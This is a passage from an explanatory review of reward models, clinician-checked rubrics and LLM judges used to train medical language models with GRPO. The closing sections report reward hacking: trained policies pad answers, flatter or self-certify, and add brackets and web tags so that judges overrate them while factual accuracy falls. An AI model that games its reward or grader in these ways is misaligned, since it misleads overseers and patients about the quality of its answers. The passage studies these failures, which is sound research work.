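ClinRM learned the criteria from 18,569 examples that contain no panel votes. Lin and colleagues collected 4,474 psychiatry articles published between January 2020 and October 2025, including guidelines, systematic reviews, trials and case reports. GPT-5 extracted the main findings and wrote multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations. The team then produced versions of the explanations with deliberate faults, such as a wrong cause or a disordered argument. Each example includes a score on every criterion and the reasons for each score.

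Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to write out these scores, so ClinRM learns by imitation rather than by comparing pairs. It scores the policy's answer given the question, the options and the reference answer. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that reward models that write their scores as text usually produce only yes-or-no verdicts or points on a short scale. ClinRM can therefore give two answers the same score much more often than a Bradley-Terry model would.

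Five experts checked a random 10% of the examples against the source articles and accepted 1,543 of 1,857, or 83.1%. If the rest are similar, about 3,100 of the training examples have some defect. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than a policy's own errors, such as a plausible argument that can lead to the wrong drug.

The psychiatrists influenced ClinRM mainly through the criteria, while GPT-5 and the articles supplied most of the content. This saves a great deal of expert time. In the later check of ClinRM, three clinicians each assessed 1,042 answers. These 3,126 assessments are less than 2% of the number that one pass of live scoring would need.

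### Replacing the answer key inside GRPO

The policies were four sizes of model from the same Qwen3 family. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each on the 7,112 training questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning in two ways. Standard GRPO rewarded an answer if its final option matched the key, while ClinMPO used ClinRM's total score as the reward. The starting model, questions and update rule were otherwise the same. The update rule includes division by the group's standard deviation, which appears in their equations but not in their diagram.

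The table shows accuracy on 1,737 test questions, which 300 senior medical students also answered.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 24.76% | 28.27% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.09% | 30.69% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.61% | 31.03% |
| ClinMPO | 30.40% | 32.35% |
| Medical students | 30.85% | 30.85% |

ClinMPO's gains over the base models are unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.0002 for the smaller model and 0.01 for the larger). But the effect of changing the reward is ClinMPO's lead over standard GRPO, which is 31 questions for the smaller model and 23 for the larger. If the two versions' correct answers were statistically independent, these differences would be about one standard error. ClinMPO beat GRPO at all four model sizes, and in 17 and 16 of 24 question categories for the two models in the table, so a small real advantage is plausible.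 Lin and colleagues also report that performance on non-psychiatric questions stayed the same or improved in most comparisons.

The advantage may have little to do with psychiatric judgement. Qwen3-8B probably answered about nine in ten of the training questions correctly before training. In many groups, every answer would have matched the key, and the policy would have learned nothing from them under standard GRPO. ClinRM could still distinguish between correct answers, so the policy had more to learn from. A reward model with different criteria, or the untrained Qwen3-8B as a judge, might have produced a similar gain. Training a policy with each would show how much the psychiatrists' criteria contributed.

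### A test made of questions that models missed

Scores near 30% are only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, though some of these questions have as many as ten. The scores are low mainly because Lin and colleagues kept the harder questions for the test. They gave 8,849 psychiatric questions from six public datasets to 13 language models. Questions that at least nine models answered correctly became the training set, and the other 1,737 became the test set. GPT-4o answered 84% of all the questions correctly but only 33% of the test questions.

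Some questions may have entered the test set for reasons other than difficulty. Lin and colleagues counted missing predictions as wrong, and one of the 13 models, Grok-4, had predictions for only a third of the questions. Qwen3-8B was also among the 13, so the test was selected partly on the mistakes of the model that later served as its baseline. This may exaggerate the larger model's improvement. It is less likely to explain the improvement of the smaller model, which was not among the 13 and improved more.

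This kind of selection also picks out questions with wrong answer keys, because good models tend to all get them wrong. If 2% of the original questions had a wrong key and nearly all of those ended up in the test set, they would make up about 10% of it. Five psychiatrists reviewed only a random 30% of the questions.

There is evidence of such faults in the source datasets. For *Medmarks* (2026), a practising physician reviewed samples from several collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA, two of Lin and colleagues' sources, and found many questions ambiguous or impossible to answer as written, for example because they referred to a missing heart tracing. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians chose the keyed answer on only 51% to 59% of MedQA questions, many of which came from a set on which a language model had also done badly. In 97 cases, neither of two clinicians chose the keyed answer.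 The key may have been wrong, the question may have been hard, or the mostly British clinicians may have followed different practice from that tested in the American examination.

The difficulty of the questions must also explain part of the result. GPT-4o scored 30.4% on the text questions in *MedXpertQA* (2025), another of the six sources. A strong model can also answer many of the test questions correctly. In the screening, GPT-5 answered 7,919 of the 8,849 questions correctly. Even if it got every training question right, it must have answered at least 807 (46%) of the test questions correctly.

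The same calculation gives DeepSeek-R1, an open model, at least 722 correct answers, or 42%. Lin and colleagues report that their larger ClinMPO model ranked first among 31 open-source entries, but DeepSeek-R1 was not one of them. The students in the comparison all came from one Chinese medical university, and some of their questions were in English, so their score of 30.85% may partly reflect language and unfamiliar examinations.

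ClinMPO appears to have done more than add knowledge to the base model. Whether a ClinMPO model answered a question correctly had almost no correlation with whether its base model had (between −0.03 and 0.03), compared with a correlation of 0.28 to 0.39 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a substantial reorganisation of the model's responses. The near-zero correlation also implies that the larger model gave wrong answers to about two-thirds (roughly 330) of the 491 questions its base model had answered correctly, while correctly answering about 400 that the base model had missed.

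### The check against three clinicians

Lin and colleagues tested ClinRM on 521 of the test questions. Three clinicians scored the answers of the base 8-billion-parameter model and its ClinMPO version without knowing which model had written each answer. For each criterion, a majority vote decided whether the panel preferred one answer or considered them tied. ClinRM's scores were likewise used to determine a preference or a tie.

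| Criterion | Pairs on which both had a preference | Same preference |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 205 of 521 | 147 (71.7%) |
| Clarity and concision | 152 of 521 | 152 (100%) |
| Organisation and logical coherence | 72 of 521 | 70 (97.2%) |

These percentages exclude every pair that either the panel or ClinRM rated a tie, so ClinRM isn't penalised for rating a pair a tie when the panel had a preference. Lin and colleagues also plot two stricter measures, one covering every pair on which the panel had a preference and one that also counts ties, but they give numbers only for the lenient measure.

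The clinicians' average scores allow a rough estimate of the first stricter measure. On clarity, the average favoured one of the answers in about 346 pairs, and ClinRM matched the panel on 152. If the majority verdicts followed the averages, ClinRM's agreement was 44%. The same method gives about 40% for clinical accuracy and 29% for organisation. The true figures could be higher, because one clinician's preference can shift an average without creating a majority.

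Inconsistency among the clinicians probably does not explain ClinRM's errors. For the five clinical items, Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among three or more raters, ranged from 0.63 for symptoms to 0.89 for differential diagnosis. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.87 for clarity and 0.91 for organisation. Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists agreed far less, but they used five-point scales and judged open-ended conversations. Lin and colleagues' clinicians used two-level scores and could see the reference answer, which probably increased their agreement.

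A more serious problem is that one answer in every pair came from the ClinMPO policy, which was trained to score well with ClinRM. Among the pairs where the clinicians' average scores differed, they also favoured the ClinMPO answer about 69% of the time on clinical accuracy, 96% on clarity and 95% on organisation. A rule that always chose the ClinMPO answer would therefore have agreed with them almost as often as ClinRM did. The comparison is approximate because the subsets of pairs are not identical, but 69% is well within the 95% confidence interval for ClinRM's 71.7% (65.5% to 78.2%).

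Testing a reward model on answers optimised against it can still be useful, because its weaknesses are most likely to appear there. If, in most of the 58 disagreements on accuracy, ClinRM scored the trained policy's answer higher and the clinicians preferred the base model's, that would suggest overoptimisation. A table showing the direction of each disagreement would settle this. A fairer test of ClinRM's usefulness during training would compare several answers from the same policy, since those are the answers it has to rank in GRPO.

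### Clearer answers that were wrong

The clinicians rated the ClinMPO answer higher on clinical accuracy for 49% of questions and lower for 22%. Clarity improved for 64% and got worse for about 2.5%. The results differ most between questions where training changed the final answer from right to wrong and those where it changed the answer from wrong to right.

| Change in the final answer | Clinical accuracy | Clarity | Organisation |
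|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +2.18 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Wrong both times | +0.42 | +0.91 | +0.24 |
| Right to wrong | −1.88 | +0.38 | +0.25 |

When ClinMPO training turned a right answer into a wrong one, the clinicians still considered the new answer clearer and better organised. They could see the reference answer, so they knew the conclusion was wrong. Their ratings were reasonable, since a mistaken argument can be easy to follow. Judging from the overall accuracy figures, training probably turned right answers into wrong ones on about 100 of the 521 questions.

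The loss of accuracy and the gain in clarity are visible only because the criteria were scored separately. A single preference between the two answers would have combined them. The combined reward offers some protection against answers that are clearer but less accurate, because the average total fell by 1.25 points in the right-to-wrong cases. However, the total rose by 1.57 points where both answers were wrong. GRPO can therefore reinforce the best-presented wrong answer when none of the sampled answers to a difficult question is right.

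The criterion for clarity may discourage useful checking. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a therapist feels hostile towards a client who resembles the wife he is divorcing. The keyed answer is to consult another psychologist about whether to continue the therapy. The base model wavered between two other options and overlooked this one, while the ClinMPO model chose it directly. In their notes, the clinicians criticise the base model for its hesitation as well as its mistake, and the criteria list "repetitive reconsideration" as a fault. The more direct model gave the better answer in this case, but a reasoning model sometimes catches an error by reconsidering. A reward for concision makes that less likely unless a higher clinical score makes up for the lost reward.

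## Rewarding answers against rubrics that clinicians have checked

Lin and colleagues scored every answer on the same seven criteria. A rubric written for one question can be much more specific. For the man on warfarin, it could list the blood test itself. An LLM judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, this reward allows reinforcement learning on questions that have no answer key and adds information about the reasoning on questions that do.

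### From a checklist to an advantage

Each criterion has a weight $p_i$, which is positive for something a good answer includes and negative for something harmful. Nagar and colleagues calculate the reward as

$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i>0} p_i}\right)$$

The numerator adds up the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets, including negative ones. The denominator is the highest possible total, and the clip turns any result below zero into zero. Suppose the policy writes four answers for the man on warfarin:

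| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends paracetamol | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advises a clotting test within a week | +8 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lists signs of bleeding to watch for | +4 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests adding ibuprofen on bad days | −10 | No | No | No | Yes |
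| **Total** | | 16 | 12 | 8 | −2 |
| **Reward** | | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Advantage in GRPO** | | 1.18 | 0.51 | −0.17 | −1.52 |

GRPO reinforces the answer with the blood test most strongly and pushes hardest against the one that suggests ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding. However, an answer can make up for dangerous advice by meeting other criteria. One that met all four positive criteria and also suggested ibuprofen would score 0.50, more than Answer 3, whose only faults are omissions. A developer could prevent this with a larger penalty, or by setting the reward to zero for any answer containing seriously dangerous advice. Clipping also turns totals of −2 and −10 into the same reward of zero, which hides differences among the worst answers.

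Dividing each rubric score by the highest possible total makes scores comparable between questions. If the rubric is the only reward, this does not change the advantages in ordinary GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Nagar and colleagues also reward correct formatting, with up to two points compared with one for the rubric. The formatting rewards no longer affect the advantages once every answer in a group has the right format.

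### Rubrics written by models

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward with GRPO. GPT-4o used reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, averaging 7.5 criteria each. A seven-billion-parameter policy then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them. In one version, the judge gave a verdict on every criterion and a formula combined the verdicts. In another, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better overall.

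HealthBench has rubrics written by physicians, so Gunjal and colleagues could compare them with rubrics written by a model. They trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
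| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those written by a model with a good reference answer to work from. Expert knowledge still seems to matter, but the reference answer can supply it. The score was 37.2% with or without criteria about harmful mistakes. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting the most important mistakes when writing rubrics, which may take clinical experience. In their main comparison, GPT-4o mini marked answers during training and also marked the finished policies, so part of the improvement may come from the policies learning what that judge rewards.

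### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for how it used evidence as well as for its final answer. The model can search medical texts before it answers. The rubric follows the five steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision.

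The team designed 26 initial criteria with clinicians. An automatic procedure tested them on 300 examples of reasoning, merged overlapping criteria, rewrote those that seldom applied and removed those that almost all or almost no answers met. A medical expert edited the remaining 15. The removal rule suits GRPO, which gets no training signal when all the answers in a group score the same. But the rule also tends to remove criteria about rare, serious errors, because nearly every answer in a small sample avoids them.

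An LLM judge marks each step only on the criteria relevant to it, and the software compares the step with others taken in similar circumstances. The advantage of step $k$ in answer $i$ is

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{O} + \lambda A_{i,k}^{P}$$

where $A_i^{O}$ comes from whether the final answer is correct, $A_{i,k}^{P}$ comes from the rubric, and $\lambda$ is 0.05. The rubric therefore has little influence when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, the first term is zero and the rubric provides the whole signal.

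When GRPO rewarded only correctness, average accuracy across seven medical benchmarks was 41.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 56.5% for a model with four billion. Adding the step-by-step rubric raised it to 47.8% and 61.2%. When Zhang and colleagues instead gave the whole answer one rubric score, accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8%. With a single score, a search step gains or loses credit for how well later steps use its results.

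These accuracy figures measure agreement with answer keys, so the models cannot have raised them merely by learning what the rubric judge scores highly. The figures are therefore stronger evidence than a higher rubric score would be. However, they concern examination questions, and they show the value of feedback on each step rather than of having clinicians help write the criteria.

### Rubrics written with knowledge of what happened next

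Nagar and colleagues built CLR-voyance for hospital decisions that have no answer key, such as whether to change a dose of vancomycin. They took patient records from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital data, and split each one at a random point, usually near the middle of the stay. The policy receives only the part before the split.

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives both parts of the record. It writes a question that a clinician could answer from the earlier part, together with a reference answer supported by at least one later event. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, procedures and decisions under uncertainty. The same model then writes a rubric for that patient, with weights from −10 to +10, and uses it to score the policy's answers. In the vancomycin case, the later part would show whether the hospital team changed the dose.

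The rubric draws on real decisions rather than a model's general medical knowledge. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later events would reflect successful care. But a patient can recover despite a poor decision, and a different decision might have worked as well. The rubric is supposed to contain only what a clinician could have known at the time, but a few criteria included later events, which penalises reasonable answers.

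### How much GRPO contributed

The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using eight answers per question, and tested it on 7,927 hospital admissions that it had not seen.

| Model | Average rubric score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.28% |
| After SFT on the reference answers | 52.36% |
| After GRPO | 77.95% |
| After GRPO and merging | 84.91% |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 77.83% |

SFT did badly because the reference answers were short and usually mentioned one action, while the rubrics rewarded several. GRPO added 2.67 points, and merging added another 6.96, about 72% of the total gain.

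Merging here means calculating how GRPO changed each weight, keeping only the largest changes (about 15%) and adding those back to the original model. Discarding most of the changes therefore improved the score more than the training had. Nagar and colleagues suggest that merging restored the original model's wide vocabulary of drug names and anatomical terms. Restoring vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the merged model scored 80.77% on accuracy, far above both the original model (66.57%) and the GRPO model (69.21%). The 84.91% score comes from the whole procedure, and the rubric reward alone only brought the model level with GPT-5.

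The comparison with GPT-5 also gives the trained model an advantage. Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics, supplied the reward and marked the test, so only CLR-voyance had been trained on the grader's scores. On HealthBench, which the team did not use for training, the merged model scored 0.415 and the original 0.364, so some of what it learned must carry over to rubrics written by physicians.

### Two surgeons and two family doctors

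Four physicians then assessed the merged model in three rounds. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged spine cases, and two family doctors judged obesity cases. In the first round, they compared pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Compared with | Surgeons, spine cases | Family doctors, obesity cases |
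|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% (78 to 91) | 48.0% (41 to 55) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% (88 to 97) | 82.2% (76 to 87) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% (82 to 94) | 62.7% (56 to 69) |

Both groups found CLR-voyance's answers exhaustive, but they valued this differently. The answers averaged about 8,300 characters on the main test, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. One surgeon approved because "missing something is medical negligence" and a clinician can choose from a full list. One of the family doctors wanted the answer at the start, with the most important tests listed first and the rest marked as optional, because a clinic can't afford to order everything.

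Weighting the two groups equally would give a win rate of about 67% against GPT-5, a figure that describes neither group. A reward based on that average would keep favouring exhaustive answers, even in clinics where they lead to unnecessary tests. Nagar and colleagues conclude that clinicians should be able to control how the model responds.

The two family doctors behind the 48.0% often disagreed with each other. Both judged 97 of the comparisons with GPT-5, and they chose different answers in 69. If each had tossed a coin, they would have disagreed about 48 times. They probably had opposite preferences that averaged out near half, which makes it hard to speak of a single family-medicine view. Most of the physicians' written comments also came from one of them. With two people in each group, the study cannot separate the effect of specialty from personal taste or from differences between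 the cases.

The surgeons' result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Only one surgeon judged 53 of the 86 comparisons with GPT-5. The surgeons' median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds. If those times include reading, the surgeons cannot have read two answers of typical length in full. The longer answer won 88.9% of their decisive verdicts, compared with 64.3% for the family doctors, so the surgeons may have preferred some answers partly because they looked thorough.

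### What the physicians did to the rubrics

In the second round, the physicians reviewed the rubrics for 101 patients before seeing the model's answers. They could reject, reword, add or reorder criteria.

| | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria accepted as relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Criteria reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Criteria added, as a share of the originals | 2.7% | 0% |

One surgeon made all 30 additions and 33 of the 38 changes in wording. In many of the additions, the surgeon called for a physical examination first or took into account that the patient had just had an operation. The family doctors' silence is harder to interpret, since they may have approved of the rubrics or preferred to express their views through the marking.

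The physicians accepted only 27 of the 71 negative criteria (38%), compared with 89.1% of criteria overall. Gunjal and colleagues got no benefit from such criteria, which fits this result. Models seem to be worst at writing the part of the rubric intended to catch unsafe answers.

The physicians could not change the rubric weights, so their review does not show whether a missed drug interaction should lose three points or ten. Their edits in this round also could not have affected the model they were assessing, because it was already trained. Nagar and colleagues also used clinicians' edits as examples for the model that writes the rubrics, but clinicians would not have seen the rubrics for most training questions.

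### Agreement between the judge and the physicians

In the third round, the physicians marked CLR-voyance's answers against the edited rubrics. The Qwen3-32B judge gave the same verdict as the physicians on 76.7% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.419. That is moderate agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, just above fair, although Nagar and colleagues cite the scale and call the agreement "substantial". The physicians agreed more closely with one another, with a kappa of 0.702.

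The judge did best on accuracy (0.529) and worst on the quality of communication (0.241), where the surgeons and family doctors themselves had different standards. Larger or more specialised judges hardly helped, with a kappa of 0.421 for the medical model MedGemma-27B, 0.420 for GPT-5 and 0.414 for GPT-4.1. Showing the open models five examples of physicians' verdicts also made little difference.

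When the verdicts were combined into one score per answer, the correlation between the judge's scores and the physicians' was 0.478. In GRPO, though, the judge has to rank eight answers to the same question. The study doesn't show whether it can do this as a physician would, because the physicians marked only one answer to each question.

Other studies suggest that agreement with clinicians depends heavily on what the judge has to decide. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed LLM judges in healthcare and found them closest to clinicians on objective qualities. In one study it describes, five judges averaged 97.6% accuracy on whether an answer matched scientific consensus, but 68.2% on missing content and 48.6% on empathy. A case-specific rubric can help with missing content by replacing a general question about omissions with a narrow one, such as whether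 the answer mentions a blood test.

LLM judges can agree closely with physicians on a narrow question without making every distinction that physicians make. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tests whether models give in to simulated emergency patients. Its panel of three LLM judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the model gave in (kappa 0.957 and 0.936), but the physicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the 95 conversations as avoidance, a label the panel never used.

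Judges can rate answers as safer or less safe than experts do, so a developer has to check each judge on the task it will perform. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), an Indonesian nutrition benchmark, finds that two judges came close to expert agreement on facts and completeness but rated answers as safer than the experts did. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), the judge's safety scores were on average 0.95 points lower than clinicians' scores.

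### Judges that prefer their own answers

Nagar and colleagues also asked five models to choose one answer from each pair in the first round, and compared their choices with the physicians' unanimous verdicts. Kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.64 on obesity cases. On spine cases it ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, even though MedGemma-27B agreed with the surgeons 78.4% of the time.

Percentage agreement is more informative than kappa here because the surgeons' unanimous verdicts favoured CLR-voyance in 78 of 79 pairs. A rule that always chose CLR-voyance would have matched them 99% of the time and still had a kappa of zero, which is an extreme case of the kappa paradox. When the surgeons agreed on a winner between CLR-voyance and GPT-5, MedGemma-27B matched their verdict 40.9% of the time, and Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 each matched it 9.1% of the time. GPT-5 never matched it, because it chose its own answer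 every time.

Nagar and colleagues treat this as self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. That may be part of it, but Qwen3-32B also chose GPT-5's answer in about nine of ten pairs, even though it belongs to the same model family as CLR-voyance. Most of the judges disagreed with the surgeons about these answers. GPT-5 also favoured its own answers less on obesity cases, where it matched the family doctors more often than it would have by always choosing its own answer.

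Better evidence comes from studies that hold the quality of the answer fixed. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it themselves. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, and combining several judges reduced the bias without removing it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own medical answer with how other judges rank the same answer. Every judge favoured its own answer. The bias remained in seven of eight judges when the researchers removed the rubric. Revealing which model had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the models' names gives little protection.

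Self-preference, a judge model's bias towards answers from its own model family, affects training less directly than testing. A fixed bonus for that family cancels out within a GRPO group because the same policy wrote every answer. If the judge also scores a particular style higher, that difference remains within the group, so the policy moves towards that style. The fixed bonus no longer cancels out when the same judge later compares the policy with a model from another company.

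### Rwandan clinicians and five judges

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, whereas most medical test data comes from hospitals and examinations. The health workers wrote questions they might ask when seeking clinical advice, and five language models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners scored the answers to 524 questions from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. Two of them scored each answer independently, then discussed any difference of more than one point.

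Five LLM judges scored the same answers. A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude-4.1-Opus, was equivalent on four of the 11 criteria. GPT-5 was generally too harsh and Gemini-2.5-Pro too lenient. A weighted combination of judges was equivalent on five criteria, but a simple average of all five judges was equivalent on only one.

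For GRPO, a judge's harshness or leniency matters less than whether it ranks answers correctly, and the judges' rankings agreed only weakly with the clinicians'. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank everything alike and 0 when their rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.24 between a judge and a clinician, 0.37 between two clinicians, and 0.51 between two judges. Because the judges agreed with one another more than with the clinicians, agreement among several judges is poor evidence that a clinician would agree.

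All the judges failed on demographic bias, meaning unfair assumptions based on characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity. They gave nearly every answer a perfect score, although the clinicians found problems in some. Used as rewards, scores that vary so little would give the policy little reason to avoid such bias. Four of the five judges' scores were also further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

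The clinicians were also biased, favouring answers written by other clinicians more strongly than any judge favoured answers from its own model family. Williams and colleagues point out that when a judge disagrees with clinicians, the judge may be right. The study had no independent standard of correctness to settle this.

### What a judge cannot replace

The reasons for using a judge are mainly practical. In the Rwandan study, the most expensive judge cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. The judges were also very consistent, with an average kappa of 0.90 between repeated runs of the same model. But a judge can also be consistently wrong, and in training it may repeat the same mistake over hundreds of thousands of answers.

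Physicians can also notice errors that the rubric doesn't cover. In 14 of the obesity cases, one family doctor found that CLR-voyance had described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack, when the patient was a woman in her seventies. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised a case before they trained it. Someone writing a rubric for a woman's diabetes treatment would have no reason to include a criterion about a nonexistent male patient, and the model still made the error after training, despite an average score of 84.91%. For more than six months, the model has drafted parts of patients' notes at a public hospital, where clinicians can correct each draft before saving it. Nagar and colleagues now propose a separate reward for staying faithful to the patient's record.

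A single judge would also have given one verdict on each of the 69 pairs that divided the family doctors, with no sign that they had disagreed. Adding more judges does not reliably solve this. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians about whether answers showed appropriate uncertainty. Requiring all four to approve an answer gave a kappa of 0.56 with that clinician, barely above the best single judge's 0.55. Counting two-to-two splits as approval gave only 0.30.

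## What training for approval does to the answers

A reward model or LLM judge that agrees closely with clinicians about a policy's usual answers can still be a poor guide during training, because training changes the answers. Each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including some that score highly only because the reward model or judge overrates them. Overoptimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving. Many researchers call this reward hacking, especially when the policy has learned a particular trick.

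### When thoroughness is cheaper than correctness

Suppose an LLM judge gives an answer four points if its main advice is right and one point for each further recommendation. This scoring works reasonably well before training, because a model that recognises the patient's condition usually makes more recommendations, so fuller answers are more often right. But each further recommendation has a 5% chance of being harmful in a way the judge misses. An answer is sound only if its main advice is right and none of its further recommendations is harmful.

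| Policy | Main advice right | Further recommendations | Average reward | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2 | 4.0 | 45% |
| Early in training | 60% | 4 | 6.4 | 49% |
| Late in training | 62% | 10 | 12.5 | 37% |

Writing one more recommendation earns the policy one point, as much as it would gain by raising its chance of being right by 25 percentage points. The imbalance is greatest in GRPO groups whose answers all give the same main advice, because their rewards then differ only by the number of recommendations.

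*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) formally defines a reward as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set earns less reward than another but has higher true quality. The early and late policies in the table are such a pair, but the first two are not. A validation study that uses only answers from before training could therefore find nothing wrong.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking quality throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then used PPO to train a policy to maximise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose and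 then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it later. Quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more training before quality falls. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many clinician judgements are enough.

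They also worked out what random error would do by itself. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, choosing answers with higher scores raises true quality by

$$\text{rise in score} \times \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{quality}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The fraction is the reliability of the scores. With the single-rater reliability that Jafari and colleagues found for correctness, an answer scored one point above average would be only about 0.2 points better than average. Random disagreement makes progress look larger than it is, but it can't make quality fall. The gold score did fall, so random disagreement can't explain the whole result. The gold model's scores were also completely consistent, which no clinician panel's scores could be.

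### Rubric rewards under GRPO

Two studies from Scale AI found the same rise and fall when they trained models on medical rubrics with GRPO. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both marked the trained model's answers to 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Greater strictness could explain why the stronger judge gave lower scores, but not why its scores fell while the training judge's rose.

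In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared the training judge's decisions on individual criteria with those of three leading models. Before training, the judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with this reference group on 82.9% of medical criteria. Among the criteria that the judge newly marked as met during training, the share that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

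The judges made three common mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed content that the answer never stated, or accepted something related but less specific. For example, a judge might pass an answer that only mentions regular check-ups when the criterion asks for a clotting test within a week. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

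A better judge doesn't help with faults that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference models to compare the policy trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. The reference models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. No clinician took part in this comparison. The surgeons who liked CLR-voyance's longer answers might have cared less about conciseness, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse.

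The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%. The same policy's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, so even a test with physician-written rubrics may not detect this kind of overoptimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the simple example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the right capital, and so gives full marks to an answer that also contains a false statement.

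Policies can also learn to praise their own answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this "self-certification" among the biases of LLM judges, along with a preference for long or flattering answers. When *OPD Before RL* (2026) regraded answers with the judge instructed not to reward mere claims of correctness, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

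A policy can exploit a judge model even when the judge has the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gave a small judge model the correct solution to each grade-school mathematics problem. The policy still raised its score by adding brackets and web-page tags, and its accuracy peaked early.

### Raters who approve more wrong answers

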